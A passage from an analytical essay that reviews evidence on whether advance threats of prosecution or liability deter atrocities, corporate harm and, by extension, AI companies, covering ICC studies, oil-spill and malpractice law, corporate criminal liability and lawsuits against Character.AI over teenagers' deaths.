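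They had certainly heard the threat. In May the campaign group Human Rights Watch wrote to Macedonia's president and prime minister and to the rebels' political spokesman. In the group's *Macedonia Conflict Endangers Civilians* (2001), one of its directors said the tribunal's jurisdiction should make both sides "think carefully" about how they fought. The government also used the tribunal as propaganda. AIM's *Tulips in the Hague* (2001), a report from the capital, Skopje, describes how the state had threatened the rebels with The Hague since the crisis began.

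The restraint was incomplete. Abuses by both sides increased sharply in early August, according to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting. On 12 August, the day before the main parties were due to sign a peace agreement, Macedonian police attacked the Albanian village of Ljuboten, and ten civilians died. The attack led to the tribunal's only case from the Macedonian conflict, according to the judgment reproduced by the ICRC. The judges acquitted the interior minister, Ljube Boškoski, and sentenced a police officer, Johan Tarčulovski, to twelve years.

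Macedonia also differed from Bosnia in ways unrelated to the tribunal. The conflict was short and small, Western diplomats were pressing hard for a settlement, and the rebels said they wanted more rights within the country. McAllister herself attributes much of the deterrent effect to the low intensity of the fighting. Although there are fourteen groups, the success comes from one brief war, so it is hard to tell which of the war's features mattered.

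### Moving the graves

The tribunal's threat also led some perpetrators to hide evidence. During the Kosovo war, Clark says, NATO photographed a mass grave in the west of the province and then learned that Serb forces were trying to move the bodies. They loaded them onto trucks and drove them into Serbia. One truck ended up in a river, and the local police chief had it pulled out and was shocked to find dead civilians inside. Investigators later dug up more than 700 bodies at a police training ground near Belgrade.

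Clark sees the trucks as evidence that Milošević and his generals feared prosecution. They may also have wanted to keep the killings out of Western newspapers during NATO's bombing campaign. Either way, they feared exposure enough to organise a large operation to move the dead, but they continued the killings.

### How Jo and Simmons tested the ICC

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, lets the court try genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes when the countries concerned cannot or will not do so. The court's jurisdiction normally covers crimes committed in member countries or by their citizens, but the UN Security Council can refer other cases to it.

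*Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016), by the political scientists Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons, was the first systematic attempt to measure whether the ICC deters killing. The study followed the governments of 101 countries that had had a civil war since 1945. It covered the governments from 1989 to 2011, along with 264 rebel groups in the years when those groups were active. By 2011, 52 of the 101 countries had ratified the Rome Statute.

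Jo and Simmons measured how many civilians each government or rebel group deliberately killed in a year, using a database of media reports. The measure excludes rape, torture, the recruitment of children and deaths in crossfire. The database includes a government or group only if it killed about 25 or more civilians in the year. Where the database gave no figure, they assumed zero.

Excluding Rwanda in 1994, governments killed an average of 34 civilians a year and rebel groups killed 83. But governments killed civilians on this scale in only 27% of the years in which their country was in civil war and in 3% of other years. Since only about 30% of all years were civil war years, roughly nine in ten government observations were zeros. The results therefore depend on a fairly small number of violent years.

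Jo and Simmons then compared governments that had ratified with governments that had not. They adjusted for the type of regime, whether a civil war was under way, how many civilians the rebels were killing and whether the ICC existed yet. Their main result for governments can be written as:

expected killings after ratifying = 0.531 × expected killings without ratifying

If a government that had not joined the ICC would have killed 100 civilians, a similar government that had joined would have killed about 53. Each step up a four-point scale of how far a country had put the ICC's crimes into national law reduced the expected number of civilians killed by 39%.

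They also tested whether killings fell when the court was more active, measured by the number of preliminary examinations, investigations and arrest warrants its prosecutor had announced anywhere in the world, averaged over three years. One more such action a year was associated with 43% fewer killings by governments and 17% fewer by rebels. Ratification and changes in national law made no apparent difference to killings by rebels.

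The evidence from the court's activity is weaker than the evidence from ratification. The count of that activity is the same for every country in a given year, so there is no comparison group, and anything else that changed worldwide in those years could have produced the same pattern. Jo and Simmons distinguished the years before and after 2002, which deals with only part of this problem.

### Fear of prosecution and social pressure

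Jo and Simmons think the International Criminal Court can restrain people in two ways. Prosecutorial deterrence, as they call it, comes from fear of a trial and a sentence. Social deterrence comes from fear of how other people will respond to someone who breaks the law, such as a foreign government cutting off aid or supporters deserting a rebel leader. These responses don't require a conviction, so they can deter people even when a trial is unlikely.

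The test for social deterrence used data on human rights organisations and foreign aid. In countries that had ratified, each additional human rights organisation was associated with three to six fewer deliberate killings. In other countries, the number of organisations made almost no difference. Governments that received more aid also killed fewer civilians if they had ratified, but extra aid had little effect on those that had not. Ratification had a much weaker effect on governments that received no aid.

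So a small court can apparently have a larger effect when others can impose consequences on a government that defies it. But Jo and Simmons acknowledge that the figures do not separate fear of prosecution from fear of those other consequences. Human rights groups shame governments but also gather testimony, which makes prosecution more likely.

Colombia offers some evidence that individuals thought about prosecution itself. The Jo and Simmons draft of December 2014 cites a report that the paramilitary leader Vicente Castaño demobilised partly because he feared the ICC. The country's two main rebel groups wrote internal documents assessing how likely they were to be prosecuted.

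### Do governments join because they already intend to behave?

Jack Snyder and Leslie Vinjamuri had been sceptical of international trials for a decade. In *Trials and Errors* (2004), they argued that recent tribunals had failed to deter abuses, whereas credible amnesties had curbed them even in hard cases such as El Salvador and Mozambique. In an essay for OpenGlobalRights, they attacked the draft of Jo and Simmons's study, in which the estimated effect of ratification was larger, at about 60%.

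Their main objection was that governments choose whether to join. A government that expects to need massacres to survive has good reason to stay out, while one with no such plans risks little by joining. Members would then kill fewer civilians even if the court had no effect. Libya, Sri Lanka, Sudan and Syria had not joined, and all committed large-scale atrocities in the period. The Security Council referred Sudan and Libya to the court, and Snyder and Vinjamuri say deterrence failed in both. But because neither was a member, these failures did not count against the finding on ratification.

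They also suggested less innocent reasons for joining. A government may think the court is too weak to threaten it and sign to please foreign donors, or it may expect the court to prosecute its enemies. Uganda's government asked the ICC to pursue the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group, and many researchers suspect that it got effective immunity for its own forces in return.

According to the essay, Jo and Simmons acknowledged that in many of the countries that ratified, killings of civilians had already fallen in the year or so before ratification. This is the most damaging detail, because an improvement that had another cause, such as a new government or the end of a war, can then look like the court's effect when the years before and after ratification are compared.

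Jo and Simmons had tried to address this by matching each member with non-members that resembled it, for example in its recent wars and its commitment to human rights treaties. In the draft, the matching worked for most characteristics but not for the type of regime. On that characteristic, the two groups still differed by 0.65 on a standard scale, and researchers usually want a difference below 0.25.

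In both versions they also controlled for each country's past use of peacekeepers, amnesties, trials and truth commissions. In the draft, the effects they attributed to fear of prosecution weakened in the model that combined these controls with all the ICC measures, but in the published article the main result for governments held. They still conceded that matching cannot remove unmeasured differences. One such difference is a dictator's private estimate of whether he will need to shoot protesters.

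The estimates also moved a good deal between the draft and the article:

| Change | Fall in killings, 2014 draft | Fall in killings, 2016 article |
|---|---|---|
| Government ratifies | about 60% | 47% |
| One step of reform in national law | about 60% | 39% |
| One more ICC action a year, effect on governments | about 9% | 43% |
| One more ICC action a year, effect on rebels | 30%, as the critics reported it | 17% |

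The two versions used different statistical methods, so some difference was expected. But the estimated effect of the court's activity on governments grew from 9% to 43%, and a change that large means neither figure deserves much trust. Jo and Simmons wrote in an article for OpenGlobalRights that the exact percentages would vary with the model and the data, and that what mattered was whether there was some effect and under what conditions. That is fair, but the percentages were most of what made the study striking. Simmons had also been cautious at a meeting in March 2015, where she said that the court seemed to raise the risk of prosecution when it took action, "not so much when it backs off" (IPI, *Can the ICC Deter Atrocity?*, 2015).

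Snyder and Vinjamuri make the stronger argument. Nearly every bias they identified would make the court look more effective than it is, so the 47% estimate is probably too high. However, they did not produce their own estimate or show that the effect is zero.

### The correction on rebels

The results for rebels were less secure. The political scientist Michael Broache found that some rebel groups appeared more than once in the data, and in 2017 Jo and Simmons published a correction that did not change the findings on governments. Rebels still appeared to kill fewer civilians when the court was more active, but this result was now only marginally statistically significant. Ratification had seemed to make no difference to rebels, but after the correction it was possibly associated with more killing by them.

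Jo and Simmons had also estimated that disciplined separatist groups, which want foreign recognition, killed about 18% fewer civilians after the ICC began work. In the correction, they acknowledged that the underlying result was not statistically significant in either the original or the corrected version. The best predictors of how many civilians rebels killed were the rebels' military strength and how many civilians the government was killing.

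### Arrest warrants in Uganda and Congo

Working with Mitchell Radtke, Jo and Simmons next examined single countries month by month. In Uganda, violence by the Lord's Resistance Army rose after the country joined the ICC and fell after the court began investigating in 2004. Snyder and Vinjamuri attribute the fall to military defeats and the loss of a refuge in Sudan, and point out that the group resumed killing in Congo. Jo and Simmons replied in *Deterring Atrocities* (2017) that the effect held even after allowing for the Ugandan army's success in driving the group out. Even if they are right about Uganda, a count limited to that country leaves out the victims in Congo.

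*Justice v. The Terminator*, a newer working paper by Jo, Simmons and Park, covers the court's arrest warrants up to 2019 and reports "modest effects". Armed groups depend on some mix of foreign sponsorship, smuggling, extortion and local sympathy. The paper argues that a warrant gives outsiders a reason to stop helping, which hurts a group whose support is already weak, but a group with a generous sponsor or a profitable mine can ignore the warrant.

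Their main example is Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese commander whom the court sought under warrants issued in 2006 and 2012. He evaded arrest for years. His last group, M23, relied on neighbouring Rwanda. The United States and the European Union cut aid to Rwanda, Rwanda withdrew its support from M23, and Ntaganda surrendered around the same time, in 2013. Killings then fell below the level the authors would have expected without the court. They attribute this partly to the warrant, alongside the aid cuts and UN peacekeepers. It is hard to know how much the warrant added, since donors had other reasons to want Rwanda out of Congo.

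Researchers disagree about whether an earlier conviction in the same conflict restrained M23. The ICC's first conviction, in March 2012, was of another Congolese commander, Thomas Lubanga. In their 2014 draft, Jo and Simmons wrote that M23 afterwards promised to respect the laws of war and seemed to moderate its crimes. But Dancy's 2024 review of the field, *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention*, cites research by Broache in which atrocities and child recruitment increased after the conviction and declined only when Ntaganda surrendered.

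McAllister's later research on African civil wars, as Dancy reports it, found signs that the ICC deters rebels but not governments, roughly the reverse of what Jo and Simmons had found. The two results may be compatible. The largest effect Jo and Simmons found came from a government joining the court, which is where self-selection is most likely. McAllister studied countries at war, where the court has mostly pursued rebels and a government can keep investigators away from its own officers.

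Dancy's review contains other conflicting results. Courtney Hillebrecht studied daily events in Libya and found that combatants' conduct improved immediately after the ICC issued statements and warrants. James Meernik, using the same database, found that lethal repression of human rights protests increased over time in several countries under investigation. Broache and Juhi Kore found that the court's interventions may even have been associated with more sexual violence by government forces, though they offered no overall explanation.

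### Kenya

Kenya's ratification of the Rome Statute in 2005 did not prevent violence after the disputed presidential election of December 2007. Fighting between rival ethnic groups and shootings by police killed more than 1,100 people.

The ICC opened an investigation in 2010, and that December its prosecutor named six suspects, including Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, whose supporters had fought each other after the election. Yvonne Dutton and Tessa Alleblas, whose research Dancy summarises, found that joining the court had little discernible effect on Kenyan officials' behaviour, but that repression and killing declined once the court began its investigation and then its proceedings. The next election, in March 2013, was much less violent.

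Snyder and Vinjamuri explain the calm differently. Kenyatta and Ruto formed an alliance and campaigned against the ICC as a tool of foreign imperialism. Their communities had less reason to fight because they now had the same candidates. Kenyatta won the presidency, with Ruto as his deputy. Witnesses were bribed or murdered, and the case against Kenyatta collapsed in 2014. The case against Ruto ended in 2016.

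The charges probably helped prevent violence in 2013, partly by giving both men a reason to control their supporters while their cases were pending in The Hague. But the prosecution also gave them a popular cause and brought them together, and their alliance might have kept the peace even if neither man had feared prison. Kenya had also adopted a new constitution and reformed its courts since 2007. In 2017, after both cases had ended, police killed dozens of people during another disputed election.

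### Leaders who cannot safely give up power

Critics of the ICC also argue that it can make wars last longer. A dictator who was losing a war could once retire abroad with his money. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, left office in 2003 and accepted exile in Nigeria. Less than three years later Nigeria handed him over, and an international court sentenced him to fifty years in prison. Any leader with a similar record could see that an offer of asylum might not last.

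Dancy cites several studies that support this concern. Daniel Krcmaric found that the spread of international justice has left leaders responsible for atrocities with fewer options for exile and has prolonged some of their wars. Alyssa Prorok linked an increased risk of prosecution to longer wars, and Allard Duursma found that ICC warrants undermined negotiated settlements.

The threat of ICC prosecution might do little to prevent a first crime but a good deal to keep a leader from resigning. Jo and Simmons object that critics cannot claim both, since a court too weak to deter anyone should also be too weak to frighten leaders into fighting on. But the two claims are about different people at different times. An officer deciding whether to burn a village faces only a tiny chance that the ICC will ever charge him. A president already under an ICC warrant knows that he is a target, and he may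 lose his protection the day he leaves office. If leaders foresaw losing the option of exile, that could also discourage them from starting atrocities, and a contributor to ICC Forum notes that some researchers see both effects in the data.

Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, is a recent example. His country left the ICC in 2019, while he was in office, but the court kept jurisdiction over earlier killings in his campaign against drugs. In March 2025, after his family had fallen out with his successor, Philippine police arrested him and put him on a plane to The Hague. Other leaders with warrants may well conclude that they should choose their successors carefully or stay in power.

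Milošević's indictment, by contrast, did not keep him fighting. In May 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, the tribunal's chief prosecutor asked Clark whether to indict Milošević. Some American officials feared that an indictment would make him less cooperative. Clark urged her to go ahead because European governments would then have to stop negotiating with him. Milošević gave in about a week after the indictment became public, though McAllister suspects that the loss of Russian support mattered more.

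Amnesties avoid the problem of the trapped leader, but Snyder and Vinjamuri cite Yemen as a failure and say that an amnesty needs a plan for controlling the people who receive it. International trials have not obviously made new wars more common. By Dancy's count, internal conflicts began in 3.3% of country-years among ICC members from 1998 to 2020, and in 6.1% among non-members. These figures have the same weakness as those on civilian deaths, because peaceful countries are more likely to join the court.

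### The warrants over Ukraine

In March 2023 the ICC issued warrants for Vladimir Putin and his commissioner for children's rights, Maria Lvova-Belova, over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Russia is not a member, but Ukraine had accepted the court's jurisdiction. Putin stayed away from a summit in South Africa that August because South Africa would have had a duty to arrest him. A year later he visited Mongolia, another member, which did not arrest him. The warrant therefore restricted his travel, but less than it would have if every member met its treaty duty to arrest him. Some children have since returned home, a number of them through Qatari mediation, but Russia had diplomatic as well as legal reasons to allow this.

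Another pair of warrants provides clearer evidence about military conduct. On 5 March 2024 the court announced arrest warrants for two senior Russian commanders, Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov, for missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity system during the winter of 2022–23. Seventeen days later, on 22 March, Russia launched one of its largest attacks of the war on that system. The interval was short, and nobody knows what Russia would have done without the warrants. Still, the charges concerned a specific practice, and it continued after its commanders knew about them. Neither man had much reason to fear arrest while he stayed in Russia, just as the Serb veterans of Kosovo had felt safe inside Yugoslavia.

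### Which actors respond

An armed group is most likely to respond to the threat of prosecution if it has a working chain of command, needs help from people who object to atrocities, and has seen the court's suspects arrested. The Macedonian rebels McAllister studied fit this description, and M23 partly fit it after losing Rwanda's support. The evidence makes such an effect likely, but it comes from a handful of conflicts and doesn't provide a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

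For governments, the best available estimate is Jo and Simmons's 47% reduction, which self-selection has probably inflated. The true effect of joining could be a modest reduction or none. For rebels in general, they estimated a 17% reduction for each additional ICC action a year, but this was only marginally significant once they removed the duplicates. The Kenyan record suggests that opening a case against named people matters more than signing a treaty. Governments that can protect their own officers and do without foreign approval have shown little sign of responding.

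Dancy's own statistical results raise doubts about whether fear explains even the successes. He found less atrocity-level violence over time in countries whose nationals had received more and longer sentences from international courts. He thinks courts reduce violence mainly by expressing norms, and that fear of punishment matters only in some situations. The sentences may not have caused the decline, however, because courts usually get hold of suspects after a war has ended or a government has fallen, when violence is likely to drop anyway. But if he is right about norms, some of the lives that researchers credit to deterrence were saved because people came to think that killing civilians was wrong, or at least that their neighbours thought so.

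## Companies told in advance that they would be liable

A company that wants to do business in a country has to accept the authority of its courts, so companies should respond to advance warnings more readily than the armed groups that the ICC investigates. AI developers are companies, so the record of older industries is probably the best available guide to how they would behave. Some companies facing liability have taken more care, while others have moved the dangerous work to smaller firms or stopped doing it.

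### Diseases that appear decades later

A worker who breathes in a harmful substance may not fall ill for twenty or thirty years. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that such delays encourage companies to evade liability, because the eventual damages are large enough to make evasion worthwhile and the companies have plenty of time to arrange it. A big manufacturer can outsource the dangerous part of its production to a small firm. By the time the workers fall ill, the small firm may have closed or may lack the assets to pay damages.

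Ringleb and Wiggins ran a regression on the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980. They linked a change in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors. Greater exposure to lawsuits tended to increase that rate.

The study counted new firms and did not track whether particular tasks moved from large companies to small ones. Congress also created a federal workplace-safety agency in 1970, so firms may have stayed small partly to avoid inspectors. The pattern fits the theory, but it does not show that manufacturers deliberately got rid of their most dangerous work.

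*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of accidental releases of toxic chemicals, found more mixed evidence. It compared American states before and after they made polluters strictly liable under state hazardous-waste laws. Strict liability reduced the number and severity of releases, but only in models that allowed for the possibility that pollution had influenced the laws. This correction is sensible because states with the worst pollution may be the most likely to pass such laws, which can make the laws appear to cause the pollution. However, the result then depends on how well the researchers could predict which states would pass them.

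Small firms, which had less to lose, may have specialised in the riskier processes, although their number did not necessarily grow. So the law may have made large companies more careful while concentrating danger in firms that could not pay for an accident.

### Oil spills after the Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded in August 1990 with the Oil Pollution Act. Offshore Engineer's *OPA 90 and Deepwater Horizon* explains that the Act greatly raised liability limits and let anyone who had paid for a clean-up recover the cost, a right that only the federal government had previously held. The new limit for a large tanker was $1,200 per gross ton, or about $120 million for a ship of 100,000 gross tons, but an owner guilty of gross negligence had no limit. States could also impose unlimited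 liability, and many did.

The Act also required tankers to have double hulls, so a collision that breached the outer hull might not release any oil. Any later fall in spills could therefore have come from the owners' fear of paying or from the double hulls.

The hull rules took effect slowly, which helps to separate their effect from that of liability. According to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), tankers and barges caused 18 spills of more than a million gallons in American waters between 1973 and 1990, and none between 1991 and 1995. The law did not force any single-hulled ship out of service until 1995, and in 1994 only 10% of the world's tankers had double hulls. The Council concluded that the hull rules could not explain the improvement.

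Luck is an unlikely explanation too. Eighteen spills in eighteen years is one a year, and at that rate the chance of five years without one is *e*⁻⁵, or less than 1%. The true chance was probably higher because spills had already been declining. The National Research Council credited several changes but could not say how much each contributed. They included the higher liability, owners' greater awareness of what a spill would cost them, stricter port inspections, and better checks by the companies that hired the ships.

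Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, tried to measure the effect. They modelled the number of spills in American waters from 1976 to 2004, allowing for the amount of oil carried, the number and size of tankers, and the price of oil. They then added one variable for the years after the Act came into force and another for the share of tankers with double hulls. For spills of more than 10,000 gallons, their annual model gave:

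expected spills under the Act = *e*^(−0.993) × expected spills without it ≈ 0.37 × expected spills without it

This is a fall of about 63%, before counting any benefit from double hulls. The same calculation for all spills of more than 1,000 gallons gives a fall of about 45%. Double hulls reduced spills further in the annual data, but had no detectable effect on the number of larger spills in the quarterly data.

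The 63% figure measures more than the effect of liability, because the variable behind it picks up everything that changed in 1991, including the new inspections and audits. Homan and Steiner also had no comparison group, and large tanker spills were becoming rarer worldwide. Their model predicts that without the Act there would have been 94 spills of more than 1,000 gallons in 2004, when there were actually seven. The prediction is hard to believe, since 94 would have been far more than in 1990, after a long decline. The Act very probably reduced spills, but nobody can say how much of the reduction came from liability.

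Double hulls mattered more once an accident had happened. They reduced the average spill size by 62% for tankers and 20% for barges in accidents that the Coast Guard investigated between 2001 and 2008.

### Who carried the oil

Tanker owners had told Congress that unlimited liability would shift the trade from large, responsible companies to single-ship firms with few assets. A year after the Act passed, Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* reported that owners around the world were looking for ways to shield themselves from liability, some of which might make spills more likely. Some major oil companies did leave the tanker business, largely to avoid liability, and the National Research Council found that independent owners' share of the fleet grew as the major oil companies' share shrank.

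Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found the opposite tendency. The oil industry contracted out less after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. He argues that judgment-proof contractors cause more accidents, so hiring one can cost an oil company more than it saves if some of the liability still reaches the company.

The two findings are hard to reconcile, unless some companies left shipping while those that stayed did more of it themselves. Even the companies that hired independent ships inspected the vessels and examined their owners before chartering them, and many shared the inspection reports with one another. A company that can be sued or disgraced over its contractor's accident has a reason to check the contractor. The manufacturers Ringleb and Wiggins studied had much less reason to check theirs, because decades passed between exposure and disease.

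### Doctors with less to fear

Malpractice reforms allow a test in the opposite direction because they reduce liability. Many American states have capped non-economic damages, the money an injured patient can receive for pain and suffering. If the threat of paying damages makes doctors and hospitals careful, patients should suffer more injuries after a cap.

Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after states capped malpractice damages. They compared Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, with 26 states that did not. In a review of their working paper for Jotwell, the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom reports that these injuries rose by 10% to 15% in the states with caps. The rise was gradual, and deaths did not clearly increase. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), the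 published version, again linked caps to more preventable harm. Zabinski and Black relied on hospital billing records, which miss many injuries, and they concede that some other change in the five states might explain the result.

Engstrom also explains why an effect of this size is surprising. Only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six of those with a good claim gets nothing, so a negligent injury has roughly a 1.7% chance of leading to a payment. Even then an insurer usually pays, and the doctor's premium rarely depends on her own record. Research on ordinary crime suggests that so small a threat should have little effect. Doctors may still respond because they hate being sued, whoever pays, and hospitals face enough claims to notice a change in the average cost.

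Other researchers have found much smaller effects. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena used national hospital data from 1979 to 2005 and concluded that the existing liability system plays "at most a modest role" in improving care. In the most recent review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) cover more than 100 pieces of evidence and conclude that caps have generally not harmed patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, and hospitals stand to gain from caps, though the review states that its views are the researchers' own.

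Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. Many earlier studies counted deaths, and Zabinski and Black agree that caps did not visibly increase those. They argue that hospitals made more mistakes, most of them not serious enough to kill. Courtemanche and Garuccio also acknowledge that a study may find no effect because its estimates are too imprecise to detect one. Most of the evidence is compatible with a modest increase in non-fatal injuries, but the evidence for that increase comes largely from one study of five states.

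Doctors who treat active-duty soldiers on American military bases cannot be sued for malpractice. In another study covered by the review, Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found that these doctors ordered fewer diagnostic procedures, and they detected no harm to mothers or babies. So at least some of the testing that liability encourages seems to protect the doctor more than the patient. A clearer duty apparently improved care more than larger damages did. Frakes and Jena, also cited in the review, found that when states raised the standard of care that doctors had to meet, preventable complications fell in areas where care had been poor and stayed about the same where it was already good.

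### What the reviews of corporate crime found

Research on corporate crime, from price-fixing to pollution, offers little evidence that threats alone deter. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) sorted the evidence into 40 possible categories of legal intervention and could calculate an average effect for 19. Most of the averages pointed towards deterrence but were not statistically significant, and some pointed towards more offending. Older studies and those with weaker designs tended to report stronger deterrence, which suggests that some of the apparent deterrence came from poor methods.

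*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later study by the same team, combined 80 estimates from 58 studies. Neither new laws nor punishments had a significant effect alone. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, did deter companies, though not in every kind of study. Only combinations of measures had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. The Oil Pollution Act was such a combination, because higher liability came with closer inspection.

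These averages call for some caution. Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018) used their own data in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* to show that pooling studies of such a loosely defined subject is problematic. An average across studies of price-fixing and unsafe factories may not accurately describe either. Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020) set out plans for an updated review in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*, but a 2021 handbook chapter, *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, still relied heavily on the earlier analysis.

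### Convicting the officer who could have prevented it

Fining a company has little effect on a manager who expects to have left before the fine arrives. One alternative is to prosecute the manager. Joseph Dotterweich was the president of a small drug company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated medicines. In November 1943, the month of the Moscow Declaration, the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction, although prosecutors had not shown that he knew about the shipments.

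The court developed the rule in 1975 in the case of John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors had found rodents in one of its warehouses and written to him. They later found rodents in another warehouse, wrote again, and returned to find that the problem continued. Park said he had delegated the matter to people he trusted. The court upheld his conviction, for which he was fined a total of $250, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

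The Park doctrine applies mainly to food, drugs and other products that can endanger the public, and the basic offence is a misdemeanour with a sentence of up to a year in prison. As a deterrent, it has two advantages over fining the company. An officer cannot transfer a prison sentence to a subsidiary, and he cannot avoid liability by staying ignorant of violations. In 2015 a judge sentenced Jack and Peter DeCoster, whose Iowa egg company had caused a large salmonella outbreak, to three months in prison each, although prosecutors had not shown that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

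The history of the painkiller OxyContin suggests that such a conviction may change little. In 2007 three executives of Purdue pleaded guilty under this doctrine to misbranding the drug and agreed to pay $34.5 million between them. None went to prison. In 2020 Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to federal felonies that included misleading drug regulators between 2007 and 2017. These later offences began around the time of the earlier pleas, under managers who had every reason to know about them. Any deterrent effect on the executives' successors was too weak to keep the company within the law, though one company, particularly one that earned billions from a single drug, cannot show whether such convictions deter in general.

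### The British offence of failing to prevent

To convict a company of a crime such as fraud, British prosecutors long had to prove, usually, that someone at the very top was personally guilty. According to Cronin (2024), this "identification principle" was one of the main reasons for the Serious Fraud Office's poor record against companies. It was easier to satisfy against a small firm, whose owner is involved in most decisions, than against a multinational, and it gave directors a reason to stay ignorant of wrongdoing.

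The Bribery Act 2010 made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery by people acting on its behalf. Parliament extended the idea to tax evasion in 2017 and to fraud in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) argues for a similar offence for AI and explains how the fraud version works. Prosecutors must prove that someone associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The burden falls on the company because it holds the evidence about its own precautions.

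Companies had ample notice of both offences. Parliament passed the bribery offence more than a year before it came into force, and the fraud offence almost two years before it took effect in September 2025. The government also published guidance on what counts as reasonable, including risk assessments, training and checks on business partners. Much of this is easy to produce on paper, and a company that wants a defence has a reason to produce it whether or not it reduces fraud.

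The Bribery Act seems to have changed how some companies did business. The economist Stefan Zeume found that British companies with business in countries known for corruption lost market value when the Act passed, and then expanded more slowly there than comparable foreign firms. Training courses alone would not have caused this. It is less clear how much bribery the Act prevented, because business that a British company gives up may go to a competitor that still pays bribes.

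Few juries have considered the defence. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment contractor that had reported bribes paid by its managing director. It had argued that a firm of its size did not need elaborate procedures. By then the company was dormant and had no money, so the judge imposed no punishment. Managers at other companies may have concluded that they should improve their controls, or that they should not report any bribery they find.

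A company can have procedures and barely use them. Slabe compares the British offences with an American law that makes it a crime for a bank to wilfully run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme. TD Bank pleaded guilty under that law in 2024. It had a programme, with staff and software, but for six years it did not monitor about 92% of its transaction volume. An inspector who tested the system could have found this much earlier than a court, which could discover it only after the money had been laundered. Earlier detection may be why inspections perform better than laws alone in Schell-Busey and colleagues' analysis.

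### When liability drives out useful work

Foreseeable liability seems most likely to make a company careful when it can pay the damages, harm appears quickly, and someone outside the company checks its precautions. The tanker companies nearly met these conditions. Companies have more reason to restructure when harm is slow to appear, or when they can hand off the dangerous task to someone with few assets. An AI developer could try this by leaving the riskiest uses of its model to small operators, though Brooks's findings suggest that it would hesitate if their accidents could still be traced to it.

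Companies may also stop doing something useful because they would pay for the accidents while other people received most of the benefits. Lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine had driven most American manufacturers out of that market by the mid-1980s, and in 1986 Congress set up a compensation fund to keep the rest from leaving. Courtemanche and Garuccio find good evidence that caps on damages increase the supply of doctors in some circumstances. In one study, caps increased the number of doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits but not in those with a low risk, as one would expect if fear of liability had been keeping doctors away.

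Rubin and Shepherd make the strongest claim of this kind, associating American tort reforms between 1981 and 2000 with 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding road accidents. They suggest that lower liability made medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper. But one of the reforms, which can reduce awards when a victim's insurer has already paid, was associated with more deaths. That reform also lowers liability, so cheaper safety products cannot be the whole explanation.

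Limiting liability is the usual remedy, and Jin (1999) worked out where to set the limit for oil tankers. Raising it makes owners pay for more of the damage but discourages them from bringing oil to the United States. In Jin's model, the limit should rise until the benefit lost from reduced shipping equals the gain to society from bearing less risk and receiving larger payments. The calculation requires reasonable estimates of how often spills happen and what they cost, which can be drawn from decades of tanker accidents.

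Congress had no such record when it passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which caps nuclear power companies' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) examines the Act as a model for AI. It argues that the cap would get money to victims quickly but does nothing to limit the harm itself. Once damages exceed the cap, even a rich company has no more financial reason to prevent further harm than one that can't pay.

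## Lawsuits over chatbots and deaths

When families first sued over deaths they linked to AI chatbots, no legislature had declared that the companies would be liable. The families relied on old law about negligence and defective products, and neither side knew how courts would apply it to a program that holds conversations. The companies changed their services anyway, sometimes on the day of a suit. But each suit also made headlines and drew regulators' attention, so it is hard to tell what the companies were responding to.

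### Character.AI and its younger users

Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. Its users chat with AI characters that they or other people designed. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character Technologies, the company that runs the app. At first, the company also built its own models.

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died in November 2023, the earliest death in the lawsuits, but her parents did not sue until September 2025. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) links his death closely to a sexual and romantic relationship with a chatbot character. His mother, Megan Garcia, filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* on 22 October 2024 against the company, its founders and Google.

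That day the company announced a reminder for users who had been chatting for an hour, and changes meant to keep suggestive content away from minors. It had recently added a pop-up that directed users who mentioned suicide to a helpline. The company said it had been investing heavily in safety for six months, so the work would have begun after Setzer's death but well before the suit. The suit probably determined at least the date of the announcement.

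Two Texas families sued the company on 9 December 2024. Three days later it announced a separate, more cautious model for users under 18 and promised parental controls. Texas's attorney general opened an investigation the same day. The company introduced the controls in March 2025 as a weekly email showing parents how long their child had spent on the app and with which characters.

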